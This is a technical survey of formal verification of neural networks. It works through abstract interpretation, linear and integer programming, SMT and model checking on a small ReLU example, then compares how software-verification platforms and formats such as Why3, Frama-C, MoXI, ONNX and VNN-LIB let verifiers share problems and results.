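# Shared intermediate representations for combining neural-network verifiers

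## The verification problem and the techniques that attack it

Neural-network verification is the part of formal methods that proves or refutes statements about how a trained network behaves on every input in some region, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Programs that do this, called verifiers, use techniques that were developed separately: abstract interpretation, linear and integer programming, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solving, and model checking. Each technique needs its own encoding of the network. An intermediate representation (IR) is a data structure between the user's files and those encodings. It allows a single description of the network and the property to serve several verifiers, and a result from one verifier to help another. An IR's required contents depend on what the techniques do with a network, and a network with two inputs is enough to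 show most of this.

### The problem and its negation

A neural network is a function f that maps one vector of real numbers to another. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats it as a graph in which each node applies an operation to its inputs. Some operations are affine, meaning they compute a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. Others are activation functions, which make the network non-linear. The most common activation function in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

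A verification problem adds a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs, and asks whether

for all x: P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that verification algorithms usually work on the negated form, looking for an x such that P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. Such an x is a counterexample, and if none exists the property holds. The two forms are logically equivalent but easy to mix up. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, which treats every specification as the definition of a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. A user who writes Q and forgets to negate it will get back an input that satisfies the property, labelled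 as a violation.

The standard instance is local robustness, which *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) defines as the requirement that all samples in the neighbourhood of a given input receive the same label. For an input x₀ that the network assigns to class k, and a small number ε, P is the condition that each coordinate of x is within ε of the same coordinate of x₀, and Q is the condition that output k is larger than every other output. The negation of Q is a disjunction, because Q fails if any other output is at least as large as output k. With ten classes, a verifier has to rule out nine such cases.

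Robustness dominates the literature because it is easy to specify. Nobody can write a formula for "there is a pedestrian in the image", as Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, but robustness only requires the network's answer to stay the same near a known image. Where the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write more meaningful conditions. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. One of its properties states that if an intruder is distant (at least 55,947.691) and slow (speed at most 60) while the own aircraft is fast (at least 1,145), the network's score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. Here P is a set of limits on the inputs and Q is an upper bound on one output. The worked example below has the same form.

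### Soundness and completeness

A verifier returns "holds", "violated" (with a counterexample) or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" when the property fails. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "holds" or "violated". Neither implies the other. For example, a program that always returns "unknown" is sound but not complete.

Unsound tools can still be informative. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples many inputs, uses local search to push the most extreme outputs further, and reports that the property holds if those outputs satisfy it. Its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound, since the search may miss an input that violates the property.

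Both definitions assume real-number arithmetic, but computers round. Lemesle and colleagues deal with this in PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA, by rounding every operation in the pessimistic direction, so that the computed range always contains the real result. This mode runs only on CPUs, and users can switch it off for speed. Bugs are another problem, because soundness is proved for an algorithm, while anyone who receives a verdict relies on the program that implements it. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen entrants had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as missing its counterexample.

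### A network small enough to solve by hand

The running example is the front part of a network that *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) uses to introduce the verifier DeepPoly. The property was not in the original example.

- Inputs: x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1]
- Pre-activations: z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- Post-activations: a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂)
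- Output: y = a₁ + a₂
- Property: y ≤ 2.5

A neuron's pre-activation z is its value before the activation function, and its post-activation a is its value after. A ReLU neuron's phase is active when z ≥ 0 and a = z, and inactive when z ≤ 0 and a = 0. Both phases include z = 0.

This network is small enough to verify by algebra. Since ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2, the output simplifies to y = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|). Its maximum on the input square is 2, reached everywhere along the edge x₁ = 1, so the property holds with a margin of 0.5. A trained network with thousands of neurons has no such simple formula, so verification techniques cannot rely on one.

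### Intervals and triangles

Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values in place of single values. The analyst picks a family of sets that are easy to store, called an abstract domain, and gives each operation a rule whose result contains everything the operation could produce. The simplest domain keeps one interval per neuron. ReLU never decreases, so its interval rule only has to treat the two ends:

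if z lies in [l, u], then a lies in [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so a₁ and a₂ lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4]. The bound y ≤ 4 is true but too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier must return "unknown".

No input produces a value near 4. To reach it, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would both have to equal 2, which requires x₁ = 2. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both pre-activations depend on the same inputs. Lemesle and colleagues give a minimal example: for x in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], though the answer is always zero. But the method takes very little computation, roughly two operations for each operation in the network.

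Linear programming keeps the relations between neurons. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The affine parts of a network fit that format as they stand, but the bend in the ReLU does not. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaces each ReLU whose input can take both signs by three inequalities:

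a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l and u are lower and upper bounds on z. The boundary of the last inequality is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the three inequalities enclose a triangle that contains the whole ReLU curve between l and u. The triangle is a relaxation because it includes every true behaviour of the neuron along with some false ones. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron has only one possible phase, and a single equation describes it exactly.

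With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper edge becomes a ≤ 0.5z + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

y ≤ 0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x₂ cancels, which could not happen with intervals, and the bound drops from 4 to 3, still above 2.5. A linear-programming solver would return 3 as the maximum, reached at the input (1, 0). Both pre-activations equal 1 there, and the triangle allows each post-activation to be 1.5. The real network computes 1 for each, so y is 2 and (1, 0) is a spurious counterexample.

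Singh and colleagues obtain the number 3 without a linear-programming solver. They use abstract interpretation, in a domain that stores one lower and one upper linear expression over earlier neurons for each neuron. Their method, DeepPoly, substitutes these expressions backwards until only inputs remain and then inserts the input limits. It keeps just one of the triangle's two lower edges, because keeping both could make the number of constraints grow exponentially during substitution. Abstract interpretation and linear programming are thus less distinct than their names suggest, since the same triangle appears in both.

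The triangle relaxation loses precision because it treats each neuron separately. In *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues study a network with the same first layer as the running example and derive an inequality that links its two neurons: 2a₁ + 2a₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2. In the running example, this inequality gives y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, and 2 is the exact maximum. Finding such inequalities takes a lot of computation, because the optimal relaxation for a group of k neurons requires the convex hull of 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of phases. The method therefore works with small groups.

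Each triangle requires the bounds l and u. Ehlers first computes them with interval arithmetic, then tightens them by solving further linear programs. Loose bounds can make the result much worse. For example, −10 and 10 are valid bounds for the two neurons in the example, but with them the upper edge becomes a ≤ 0.5z + 5 and the limit on y rises to 11, far worse than the limit from interval arithmetic alone.

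### Exact encodings and their price

Integer programming adds to a linear program the demand that certain variables take whole-number values; if the other variables stay real, the problem is a mixed-integer one. A variable d that can only be 0 or 1 records the phase of a ReLU:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l(1 − d).

When d = 1, the last inequality becomes a ≤ z. Combined with a ≥ z, this gives a = z, and z ≥ 0 because a ≥ 0. This is the active phase. When d = 0, the constraints force a = 0 and therefore z ≤ 0, which is the inactive phase. The remaining inequality in each case (a ≤ u when d = 1, and z ≥ l when d = 0) holds automatically if l and u are valid bounds on z.

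If the bounds are invalid, the encoding removes true behaviours and the verifier becomes unsound. Suppose both neurons in the example are given the false upper bound u = 0.5. The encoding then caps each post-activation at 0.5, and a solver will "prove" y ≤ 1 although the input (1, 0) produces 2. The error comes from the bound supplied to the solver rather than the solver itself, and any exchange between verifiers carries this risk.

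The integer form reduces to the triangle when d can take any value between 0 and 1. The third inequality then requires d ≥ a/u and the fourth requires d ≤ (z − l − a)/(−l). If the other two inequalities hold, a suitable d exists exactly when a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). An integer-programming solver that starts with this continuous version therefore starts with the bound y ≤ 3, and gains precision as it fixes the phase variables.

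SMT solving needs no bounds at all. A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a Boolean formula, and an SMT solver couples it with procedures for other kinds of constraint, such as linear arithmetic over real numbers. The ReLU becomes a choice between its phases:

(z ≥ 0 and a = z) or (z ≤ 0 and a = 0).

The solver picks a phase for some or all neurons, and an arithmetic procedure checks whether any real input satisfies both those phases and the negated property, which is y > 2.5 in the running example. That example has four possible combinations of phases.

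| Phase of neuron 1 | Phase of neuron 2 | y equals | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

No combination allows y > 2.5, so the property holds. Intervals gave an upper bound of 4 and triangles gave 3, both too loose to prove it, while case analysis finds the true maximum of 2.

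A network with s neurons whose phase is open has up to 2ˢ cases. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the worst-case running time of complete methods as the time for one relaxation multiplied by a factor that grows as 2ˢ. This describes the worst case for known methods and does not prove that every conceivable method must do as badly. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, which would mean about 10⁹⁰ combinations if all of them were open.

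Solvers avoid most of that enumeration by rejecting choices before they are complete. In the example, once neuron 1 is inactive, y equals a₂, and the interval bound a₂ ≤ 2 settles both remaining cases in one step. That saves one check out of four here, and on a large network a single early rejection can remove a huge number of cases. The exact technique is using an interval bound here, which comes from the technique that needs the least computation.

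Ehlers reports that the direct encoding was very hard for general-purpose SMT solvers, because they had to go through so many phase combinations. Nine years later, the networks are far larger and verification is still difficult. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, on six image classifiers trained to be certifiably robust. With 1,000 seconds for each task, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, about 5 per cent overall and over 14 per cent on one of the networks.

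### Model checking

Model checking deals with systems that keep running. It represents a system as a set of states with a rule for moving from one state to the next, and checks whether a formal property is true of all the runs that the rule allows. A network alone gives this method little to explore because, as Albarghouthi notes, its graph has no cycles, and even a recurrent network unrolls into a cycle-free graph whose length depends on the length of the input. But a network that steers a car reads the car's state, issues a command, and then reads the new state, which its command has affected. Whether the car keeps a safe distance depends on the whole sequence, so checking a single evaluation of the network cannot settle it. Bounded model checking examines all runs up to a fixed number of steps. The formula contains one copy of the network for each step, so the number of cases multiplies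 as steps are added. Ehlers cites an early experiment on balancing a pendulum, in which networks of 26 nodes already strained a state-of-the-art SMT solver.

### Why verifiers mix techniques

The weaknesses of these techniques are complementary. Methods that need little compute finish on large networks but return "unknown" too often. Exact methods settle the question if they finish, and they finish sooner when given good bounds. The 2026 competition gives a rough measure of how much combining the techniques helps. One entrant, SuperSimple, was a deliberately plain baseline that searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove the property by bound propagation, with no case analysis. Ladner and colleagues credit it with 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs in the regular track, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. The baseline ran without a GPU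 and took part in 17 benchmarks against the winner's 24, so the comparison overstates the winner's advantage. Even so, it is plausible that a simple search finds most of the violations that any tool finds, and that the additional machinery helps mainly with proofs.

The leading entrants all combine methods. α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with case splitting and cutting planes (extra inequalities that tighten a relaxation), and on smaller networks it also feeds its bounds into an integer program. Vibecheck, which placed second, uses several abstract domains together with integer programming. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, puts an abstraction inside the architecture of an SMT solver. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) classifies the current complete tools, including SMT-based ones, as forms of branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each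 case.

But each of these combinations is built into a single program. α,β-CROWN can pass a bound to an integer program because the same team wrote the code on both sides and knows which number belongs to which neuron. Verifiers from different laboratories can use each other's findings only if they share a network, a property, and names for the inner neurons. The network must match down to the weights and the meaning of each operation, since a bound proved for one function need not hold for another. The property must match, including the input region, since −2 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2 is true on the square [−1, 1]² and false on a larger one. The names must match because nearly everything worth sharing, other than a final verdict or a counterexample, is a statement about the inner neurons.

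Verifiers can misread each other's bounds because they represent neurons differently. Singh and colleagues give the pre-activation and the post-activation separate variables, so z₁ and a₁ of the running example appear in their paper as x₃ and x₅. Ehlers combines the weighted sum and the ReLU into one node, whose value is the post-activation. If one tool reports "neuron 1 lies in [0, 2]", meaning a₁, and another reads this as a bound on z₁, the second tool will treat the neuron as always active and discard every input with x₁ + x₂ < 0, which is half of the input square. It may then return "holds" for a property that fails in the discarded half. Cordeiro and colleagues observed in 2025 that VNN-LIB, the standard language for stating properties, could not refer to hidden neurons, so the tools had no common way to express even the correct bound.

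## How software-verification platforms let analysers exchange results

Researchers who verify ordinary programs faced the same difficulty earlier, as their analysers also come from different laboratories and use different techniques. They have built several ways to combine these analysers, which differ mainly in what one tool passes to another. A tool can pass on the verification problem, which in the running example is the network, the input square and the property y ≤ 2.5. It can also pass on the verdict, "holds", or a fact derived along the way, such as z₁ ≤ 2, which does not establish whether the property holds but leaves the next tool less to do.

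*Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (Beyer and Wehrheim, 2019) arranges combinations of software verifiers by how tightly they couple the tools. The loosest is a portfolio, which runs several tools on one task, in turn or in parallel, until one produces a result. CPAchecker, a verifier for C programs, won the 2013 software-verification competition (SV-COMP) with a portfolio that ran one kind of model checking for up to 100 seconds and then switched to a different analysis. A portfolio needs almost no integration work, but it wastes the time it spends on unsuccessful tools. Algorithm selection tries to avoid that waste by predicting from features of the task which tool will do best and running only that one. In both schemes, the tools share only the task.

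The tightest combinations merge two techniques into a new program, as α,β-CROWN does for neural networks, so each combination requires new code. Beyer and Wehrheim use the term "cooperative verification" for the middle ground, where existing tools stay mostly unchanged and exchange intermediate results.

### Why3: many provers, one goal

Why3 is a platform for deductive verification, which reduces the correctness of a program to logical formulas and then proves them. The user writes a program and its specification in the WhyML language. A generator translates both into logical goals, which Why3 sends to external provers (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025, *The CAISAR Platform*).

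The provers accept different logics. Z3, a widely used SMT solver, lacks two features of WhyML: polymorphic types (types with a parameter, such as "list of anything") and inductively defined predicates. Bobot, Filliâtre and colleagues, in *Why3*, translate WhyML for each prover in small steps. Why3 first produces a proof task, a flat list of declarations that ends with one goal, and then applies a series of transformations, each of which removes one feature that the prover lacks. Each prover has a text file, called a driver, that lists the transformations to apply, selects the output format, and matches Why3's symbols to the prover's built-in ones, so that Why3's integer addition becomes Z3's "+". The driver also contains text patterns for interpreting the prover's reply. For example, a reply from Z3 that begins with "unsat" means that the goal is valid.

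The ReLU shows what a transformation does. In Why3's logic a user can define it as "if z ≥ 0 then z else 0". Provers that read SMT-LIB 2, the standard input language of SMT solvers, accept this expression directly. For provers that use traditional first-order logic, Why3 rewrites such conditionals as two implications:

(z ≥ 0 implies a = z) and (z < 0 implies a = 0).

These are the two phases of the neuron, and the user never has to write them out.

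When Bobot and colleagues described Why3 in 2011, the platform took only a verdict from each prover and did not analyse proofs or counterexamples. They explain that translating a counterexample back into Why3's language would require undoing the transformations as well as parsing the prover's output. Derived facts would also need translating back. For example, if a transformation introduces a new variable, a bound on that variable is useless to a tool that received a different translation. Provers in Why3 therefore do not share intermediate findings, and a second prover that takes over a goal starts from the beginning.

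### Frama-C: a fact from one analyser, a proof from another

Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, lets one analyser build on another's results. Its analysers are plug-ins that share a representation of the program and a specification language, ACSL (ANSI/ISO C Specification Language), in which they express properties as annotations attached to points in the code. A plug-in may assume a property that it cannot prove and leave the proof to another plug-in.

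In *Combining Analyses for C Program Verification*, Correnson and Signoles demonstrate this on a short program with an array of 100 cells. A first loop stores the sum of the integers from 1 to 10, which is 55, in a variable n. A second loop fills the first n cells with values returned by an external function f. The code of f is missing, but its contract guarantees that every value it returns has some property P. The goal is to prove that the program causes no runtime errors and that the first n cells all have property P at the end.

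Value, a plug-in based on abstract interpretation, computes the possible values of each variable. With default settings, it is too imprecise about n, allowing for negative values caused by overflow, and raises an alarm about the array access. With a more precise setting, it finds n = 55 and rules out all runtime errors, but it cannot handle the statement about every cell.

Wp, a deductive plug-in, can prove that statement if the developer adds loop invariants, which are conditions that hold before every pass through a loop. One is 0 ≤ i ≤ n, where i is the loop counter. Wp proves that each pass preserves this invariant, but not that it holds at the start. There i = 0, so the invariant requires n ≥ 0, which Wp cannot prove because no annotation on the first loop provides it. Value proves the invariant, and Wp then uses it as a hypothesis to prove the statement about the cells.

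The platform stores every result with the analyser's name and settings, the property, a local status, and the hypotheses behind it. Three of the entries for this program are:

| Analyser | Property | Local status | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, at precision level 100 | 0 ≤ i ≤ n | true | none |
| Wp, with the prover Alt-Ergo | 0 ≤ i ≤ n | don't know | none needed |
| Wp, with the prover Alt-Ergo | the first n cells have property P | true | 0 ≤ i ≤ n; the first i cells have property P |

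Frama-C's kernel computes a consolidated status from these entries. For each property, it takes the most precise local status and recursively checks the status of the hypotheses. A property is valid if at least one analyser has proved it from hypotheses that are all valid. If one chain of reasoning makes a property valid and another makes it invalid, the kernel reports an inconsistency, which means an analyser is wrong or the user's axioms contradict each other. In the example, everything is proved except the contract of f, which the kernel marks as admitted.

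The same bookkeeping would catch the false upper bounds of 0.5 from the previous section. If those bounds are recorded as hypotheses, an integer-programming proof of y ≤ 2.5 that relies on them is only valid under hypothesis, one of the eleven statuses that Frama-C's *Module Property_status.Consolidation* lists. Once the input (1, 0) refutes the bounds, the status changes to "valid but dead", meaning the property is locally true but rests on a false hypothesis. Without the recorded hypotheses, the solver's "holds" would look the same as one that doesn't depend on the bounds.

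The consolidation algorithm accepts Wp's loop invariants even though they depend on each other in a cycle. In a program run, each hypothesis concerns an earlier moment than the property it supports, so the cycle is a proof by induction. Two statements about the same neuron in a single evaluation of a network have no such order. One tool could correctly report "a₁ ≤ 0.5 if z₁ ≤ 0.5" and another "z₁ ≤ 0.5 if a₁ ≤ 0.5", yet both bounds fail at (1, 0). An exchange between network verifiers would therefore have to reject this cycle. Even in Frama-C, a plug-in can explicitly declare which sets of properties may form a legal cycle, through a function documented in *Module Frama_c_kernel.Property_status*.

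The plug-ins also exchange little information in the small case. The developer wrote the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and Value only confirmed it. Value's stronger finding, n = 55, did not reach Wp. A person can annotate a few loops by hand, but a network with thousands of neurons would need a program to write the annotations. Correnson and Signoles report success on a much larger case, a confidential 50,000-line program representative of safety software in nuclear power plants. Value did most of the verification, and Wp proved assertions that Value had left open.

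### Conditions and witnesses

Frama-C's plug-ins share a kernel. Verifiers from separate laboratories have no common kernel, so they exchange files instead.

One kind of file contains a condition, which describes the part of a program's behaviour that a verifier has already covered. Beyer and Wehrheim illustrate it with a program that reads an integer x, gives two variables a and b the same starting value, and increments both in a loop. The property to prove is that a = b when the loop ends. In conditional model checking, a verifier that has proved this for x ≤ 0 can output that range as a condition, and a second verifier then only has to examine x ≥ 1.

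Few verifiers could read conditions, which slowed adoption. Researchers solved the problem with a reducer, a tool that takes the original program and a condition and produces a residual program containing the behaviour that remains to be checked. Any ordinary verifier can take the residual program as input. The equivalent for networks can be very simple. If one tool has proved y ≤ 2.5 for x₂ ≥ 0, the remaining task is to check the same network with x₂ restricted to [−1, 0].

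A witness is a file that supports a verdict. A violation witness describes one or more paths that lead to an error. A correctness witness contains invariants that help prove the program correct, such as a = b at the head of a loop. All verifiers in SV-COMP produce witnesses, and separate programs called validators use them to check the verdicts.

Conditions and correctness witnesses both carry derived facts, but errors in them have different consequences. A validator tries to rebuild the proof with the invariants it receives, so a false invariant should make the validation fail. A verifier that receives a condition skips the region it describes, so a false condition can lead to a false "holds". Beyer and Wehrheim therefore define a condition as correct exactly when no execution it covers violates the property. They warn that if tools disagree about what a file means, the combination may report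 success even though no tool has examined part of the program. The confusion between z₁ and a₁ in the previous section would cause this kind of failure.

Some systems pass invariants between tools during a proof. *Cooperative Verification via Collective Invariant Generation* presents a framework in which a master verifier delegates the search for invariants to helper tools. Existing tools can serve as helpers if adapters translate between their formats and the master's. In some cases the cooperation reduced verification time.

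Witnesses are still not universally usable, despite years of work. *Information Exchange in Software Verification* (Beyer, Huisman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seminar where developers compared their experience. The original format, based on the graph language GraphML, produced large files, and tools supported some of its features poorly. Version 2.0 uses YAML, a simpler text format. But Matthias Heizmann reported that annotations from automatic verifiers are often insufficient for deductive ones. One reason is that a true invariant can be too weak to prove by induction, a difficulty that does not arise for networks without loops. Another reason is that tools differ in which expressions they can handle, which does affect networks. For example, a verifier that stores only intervals cannot represent an inequality linking two neurons.

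At the same seminar, Cedric Richter presented a method for combining verifiers that lack these interfaces. It runs a verifier with a time limit and splits the program whenever the verifier fails to finish. After several rounds, it merges the unsolved parts into one residual program for a second verifier. Neither verifier has to read or write a special format. However, only finished cases pass between them, so the first verifier's partial results on unfinished cases are lost.

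### MoXI: a common language for model checkers

Model checkers have also lacked a common input language. In *MoXI*, Rozier, Dureja and colleagues describe a NASA project on air traffic control in which they wanted to compare a new algorithm with the state of the art. They had to re-implement two existing algorithms from scratch because the available tools were closed-source or read other languages.

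MoXI (Model eXchange Interlingua), published in 2024, extends SMT-LIB with a command that defines a system by its variables, a condition on its initial states and a condition that relates each state to the next. Programs are meant to generate and read MoXI, so it leaves out many conveniences of hardware design languages such as Verilog. It also covers verdicts and standardises the format of witnesses, which helps translators return a counterexample in the language of the original model.

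A MoXI definition can also include an invariant, but the invariant is part of the model, and the semantics excludes any execution that violates it. A tool could write a derived bound there. A correct bound leaves the system's behaviour unchanged, but a wrong one removes real behaviour from the model, and the next tool cannot distinguish it from an assumption that the engineer intended. A format for exchanging facts therefore has to keep one tool's claims separate from the system's definition.

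The tools for MoXI are still young. Johannsen, Nukala and colleagues released the first implementation in *The MoXI Model Exchange Tool Suite*. It translates MoXI into Btor2, a lower-level language that existing hardware model checkers read. Ates, Beyer and colleagues note in *MoXIchecker* (2025) that Btor2 supports only bit vectors and arrays. A network defined over real numbers, like the running example, therefore cannot use this route unless someone first encodes its arithmetic in bits. Their tool, also called MoXIchecker, analyses MoXI directly. According to SoSy-Lab's *Extending the MoXI Eco System* (2024), translating Btor2 further into C would let 26 C verifiers analyse MoXI models, but in July 2024 the developers had not yet evaluated that route, and an annual MoXI competition was only a proposal. At the 2025 seminar, Kristin Yvonne Rozier reported that the collection of public translators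 was growing quickly.

### Why network verifiers did not simply adopt these platforms

Beyer and Wehrheim stress that cooperative verification is not limited to software, and the ideas of a condition and a recorded hypothesis do not depend on C. The existing implementations are harder to transfer. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022), who present the platform *CAISAR* for verifying machine-learning models, state that Why3 and Frama-C both lacked the interfaces and tooling for networks. They knew both platforms well, since François Bobot is an author of both the CAISAR and Why3 papers and the team's institute, CEA, also develops Frama-C. When they tried Frama-C's value analysis on simple network properties, it scaled worse than a basic tool written for networks. They give no measurements, so the size of the gap is unclear.

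They attribute the difficulty to the different structure of C programs and networks. One possible reason this matters is that Frama-C and witnesses attach facts to program locations. If a network is written in C as a few loops over large arrays, all the neurons in a layer share one location in the code, so a bound on a single neuron needs an annotation about one array cell at one moment in the execution. Writing each neuron as a separate assignment gives every neuron its own location but makes the program very large. A graph of tensor operations avoids this choice because it keeps each layer as one object with numbered entries. CAISAR accordingly reuses Why3's specification language and transformations, and adds a graph representation for the network.

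## Writing the network and the property down once

When researchers began to compare network verifiers, the tools could not read the same problem files. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, introduced a framework that translates one problem for many verifiers. Their inventory of the 13 verifiers it supported shows how little the formats had in common:

| Verifiers | Network format | Property format |
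|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | its own NNET text format | none; properties sit in the source code |
| Neurify | its own variant of NNET | none; properties sit in the source code |
| Planet, BaB, BaBSB | RLV text format | RLV |
| MIPVerify | calls in the Julia language | calls in Julia |
| DeepZono, DeepPoly, RefineZono, RefinePoly | part of ONNX, or two formats of their own | shared Python interface |
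| Marabou | Reluplex's NNET, or part of ONNX | its own Python interface |
| nnenum | part of ONNX | its own Python interface |
| VeriNet | Neurify's NNET, or part of ONNX | its own Python interface |

A user who wanted to check a new property with Neurify had to add code to the verifier and recompile it. Seven of the 13 tools read ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format for trained networks, but none supported the whole format. Those seven tools had four different interfaces for stating the property.

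Incompatible formats also made benchmarks harder to reuse. The ACAS Xu networks first appeared in Reluplex's format, with their properties hard-coded in the verifier. Other researchers converted the networks to RLV for BaB and to ONNX for RefineZono, which also had the properties hard-coded. Neurify's developers had a promising benchmark called DAVE, but no other verifier had been evaluated on it. Shriver and colleagues attribute this to its format.

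Since 2021, the annual competition has required ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties, which has ended most of this disorder. Both formats had competitors, and both left problems for anyone who wants verifiers to exchange more than a verdict.

### Three representations of a network

Pham, Li and Sun (2020), in *SOCRATES*, put the whole task into one file in JSON, a text format made of nested keys and values. The file contains the model, the property and the name of the engine that should solve the task. In this format, the first layer of the running example becomes:

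```
"type": "linear",
"weights": "[[1,1],[1,-1]]",
"biases": "[0,0]",
"func": "ReLU"
```

Other keys give the input's shape and the range of valid input values, here −1 to 1. A single file makes a task easy to store and repeat, and Pham and colleagues published 12,347 such tasks. They considered ONNX unsuitable because its designers wanted to move models between training frameworks and left out features that analysis needs. ONNX does lack a standard place for a property.

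Shriver and colleagues object to putting the network and the property in one file. Checking ten properties of one large network then means storing the network ten times, and a property written for one network is hard to reuse for another. They also object that a custom format requires new conversion tools, whereas most machine-learning frameworks already support ONNX. SOCRATES can avoid the repeated storage because its files can give the address of a weights file instead of the weights. It can also generate the model part automatically from TensorFlow and PyTorch models. But developers have to extend the format and its parser for every new kind of layer. Naming the engine in the file also makes cooperation awkward, because sending the same problem to a second engine means changing the file.

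Another drawback of the JSON format for exchanging facts is that it makes the ReLU an attribute of the linear layer. The layer therefore has one entry for two sets of values, the pre-activations z and the post-activations a, and a tool that attaches a bound to the layer must also specify which set the bound applies to.

ONNX stores the network as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges carry tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. The running example needs three nodes: a matrix multiplication that turns the input x into z, a ReLU that turns z into a, and a second matrix multiplication that turns a into y. Each tensor has its own name, so z and a are separate. An ONNX file is also executable, so engineers can verify the same file they deploy without re-encoding it for the verifier.

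The weakness of ONNX is that it includes more operations than verifiers support. In 2021, Shriver and colleagues counted 31 supported operations for DNNV, 22 for ERAN (the toolbox that includes DeepPoly), 15 for nnenum, and 12 each for Marabou and VeriNet. Two tools could both accept ONNX files and still fail on each other's networks because they supported different operations.

These counts are old, but support remains partial. Ladner and colleagues report that Bright, a 2026 entrant, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations. Agate, another newcomer, could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input values. Benchmark authors sometimes adapt their networks to such limits. One benchmark contains two-level lattice networks, which naturally have several parallel computation paths. Its author stacked the paths into a fully connected network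 with many zero weights, because many tools accept nothing else. The stacked network computes the same function, but the inner layers in the ONNX file no longer match the original design.

CAISAR reads ONNX files into a graph of its own, the Neural Intermediate Representation (NIR). CAISAR's *Module Ir.Nier_cfg*, which documents an early version under the name NIER, lists the contents of a node:

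- a unique identifier
- the name from the original model, if it has one
- the shape of the tensor that the operation produces
- the operation
- the operation's parameters
- optionally, a tensor of data, such as weights

In the running example, the node that computes z would have the name "z", the shape [1,2] and a matrix multiplication as its operation. Storing both an identifier and a name is useful because the identifier always exists and is unique inside the platform, while the name links the node to the user's file. A program can also edit such a graph before translating it, as CAISAR and DNNV do.

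But NIR is a data structure inside one program, and a verifier from another laboratory receives only the text that CAISAR generates from it. The list also has no field for a bound or a phase, so in this version a node describes the problem but cannot store what a verifier has derived about it.

### VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB keeps the property in a separate file. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, describe the first version, which combines a subset of ONNX with properties in SMT-LIB. The subset contains 21 operators and covers only feed-forward networks. They left out others partly to limit the subset to operators with well-understood behaviour.

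In VNN-LIB 1.0, the assertions for the running example are:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (> Y_0 2.5))
```

The operator comes before its arguments, so the first line means X_0 ≥ −1. X_0 and X_1 are the inputs x₁ and x₂, and Y_0 is the output y. The last line negates the property y ≤ 2.5, so the property holds if no input satisfies all five lines.

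Solvers can easily parse such a file, which helped the format spread. However, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, criticise it for lacking a formal syntax, a type system and a semantics, and for expressing too little. Because the format had no formal syntax, solvers implemented incompatible variants. Published accounts even disagree about which arithmetic version 1.0 supported. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 offers the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0.

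The 2023 description contains several such traps. Demarchi and colleagues say that variable names must match the identifiers in the ONNX file, but Roy and colleagues describe a convention in which any variable starting with X is an input and any variable starting with Y is an output. For tensors with several dimensions, Demarchi and colleagues allow either one index per dimension or a single running number. They call this numbering row-major, meaning row by row, but their formula numbers the elements column by column. In a tensor with two rows and three columns, the second element of the first row is X_1 in row-major order and X_2 by the formula. If a solver and a benchmark follow different readings, they will constrain different inputs.

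Because there is no defined semantics, sources disagree even about what the output condition means. Demarchi and colleagues (2023) treat it as the set of safe outputs, while the competition treats it as the description of a counterexample. A user who follows the 2023 description would therefore make the negation error described in the first section.

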